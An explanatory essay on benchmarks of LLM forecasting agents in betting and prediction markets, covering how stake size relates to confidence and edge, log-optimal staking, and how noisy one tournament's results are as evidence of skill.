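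Betting and prediction markets can record an agent's forecast, its stake and the result. The result usually also shows how the option not taken would have turned out. After a match, for example, anyone can calculate what a bet on the other side would have paid.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four agents, using Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, bet on the tournament's 104 matches before they were played. All the profit came from bets that agreed with the market. Bets against the market won between 21% and 40% of the time, depending on the agent, and only Grok, which placed just five, made money on them. Claude mentioned the market's odds in every forecast but bet against them 58% of the time, and was the only agent to lose money overall.

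The agents also differed in how much they staked. The correlation between confidence and stake was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude. Claude's was negative because it staked more on unlikely outcomes that, by its estimates, the market had underpriced. Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, which made its results more variable.

Staking more on a less likely outcome is not necessarily a mistake in acting on a belief. A bettor who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of their money should stake the fraction

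(*q* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

where *q* is the bettor's probability and *m* is the price of a ticket that pays 1. If the bettor gives a favorite an 80% chance and the price is 0.78, the stake is 9% of their money. If the bettor gives an underdog a 40% chance and the price is 0.30, it is 14%. Claude's larger stakes on underdogs may therefore have followed from its beliefs. If so, its losses came mainly from overestimating the underdogs, which is a belief cost, and better staking rules would have treated only the symptom.

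To check this, an evaluator could compare each stake with the agent's *edge*, the difference between its probability and the market's. Grok's stakes followed its confidence closely, but their correlation with its edge was only 0.13. By this measure, Grok was not clearly better at acting on its beliefs than an agent that bets more on favorites.

Even a complete record does not contain the correct probability. An underdog with a 30% chance wins three times in ten, so we can learn little from one result about whether a bet was wise. If an agent placed 104 even-money bets of equal size, chance alone would typically move its average return by about ten percentage points in either direction. A few percent of profit or loss over one tournament is therefore weak evidence of skill.

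Another approach is to keep the forecasts the same and change only the trading. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed past markets this way and found that explicit rules for choosing bets, setting their size and limiting risk materially improved the results. The sample was modest, but better forecasts cannot explain the improvement because the forecasts were identical.

Trading too often can also be costly. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, traded heavily and lost money when the markets settled. An agent that traded at random lost less, mainly because it traded less. A simple rule based on recent price movements made a profit, mostly from one volatile Bitcoin market. These totals do not separate the model's losses from bad forecasts from its losses from trading on them too often.

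Some simulated markets leave the agent no choice about its stake. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), an agent bets only if its stated confidence is higher than the market price, and a formula sets the amount. An agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.7 spends $10 when the price is 0.6. Because these rules determine the bet from the stated confidence, the simulation can test how errors in beliefs affect a market, but not whether the models would have bet that way themselves.
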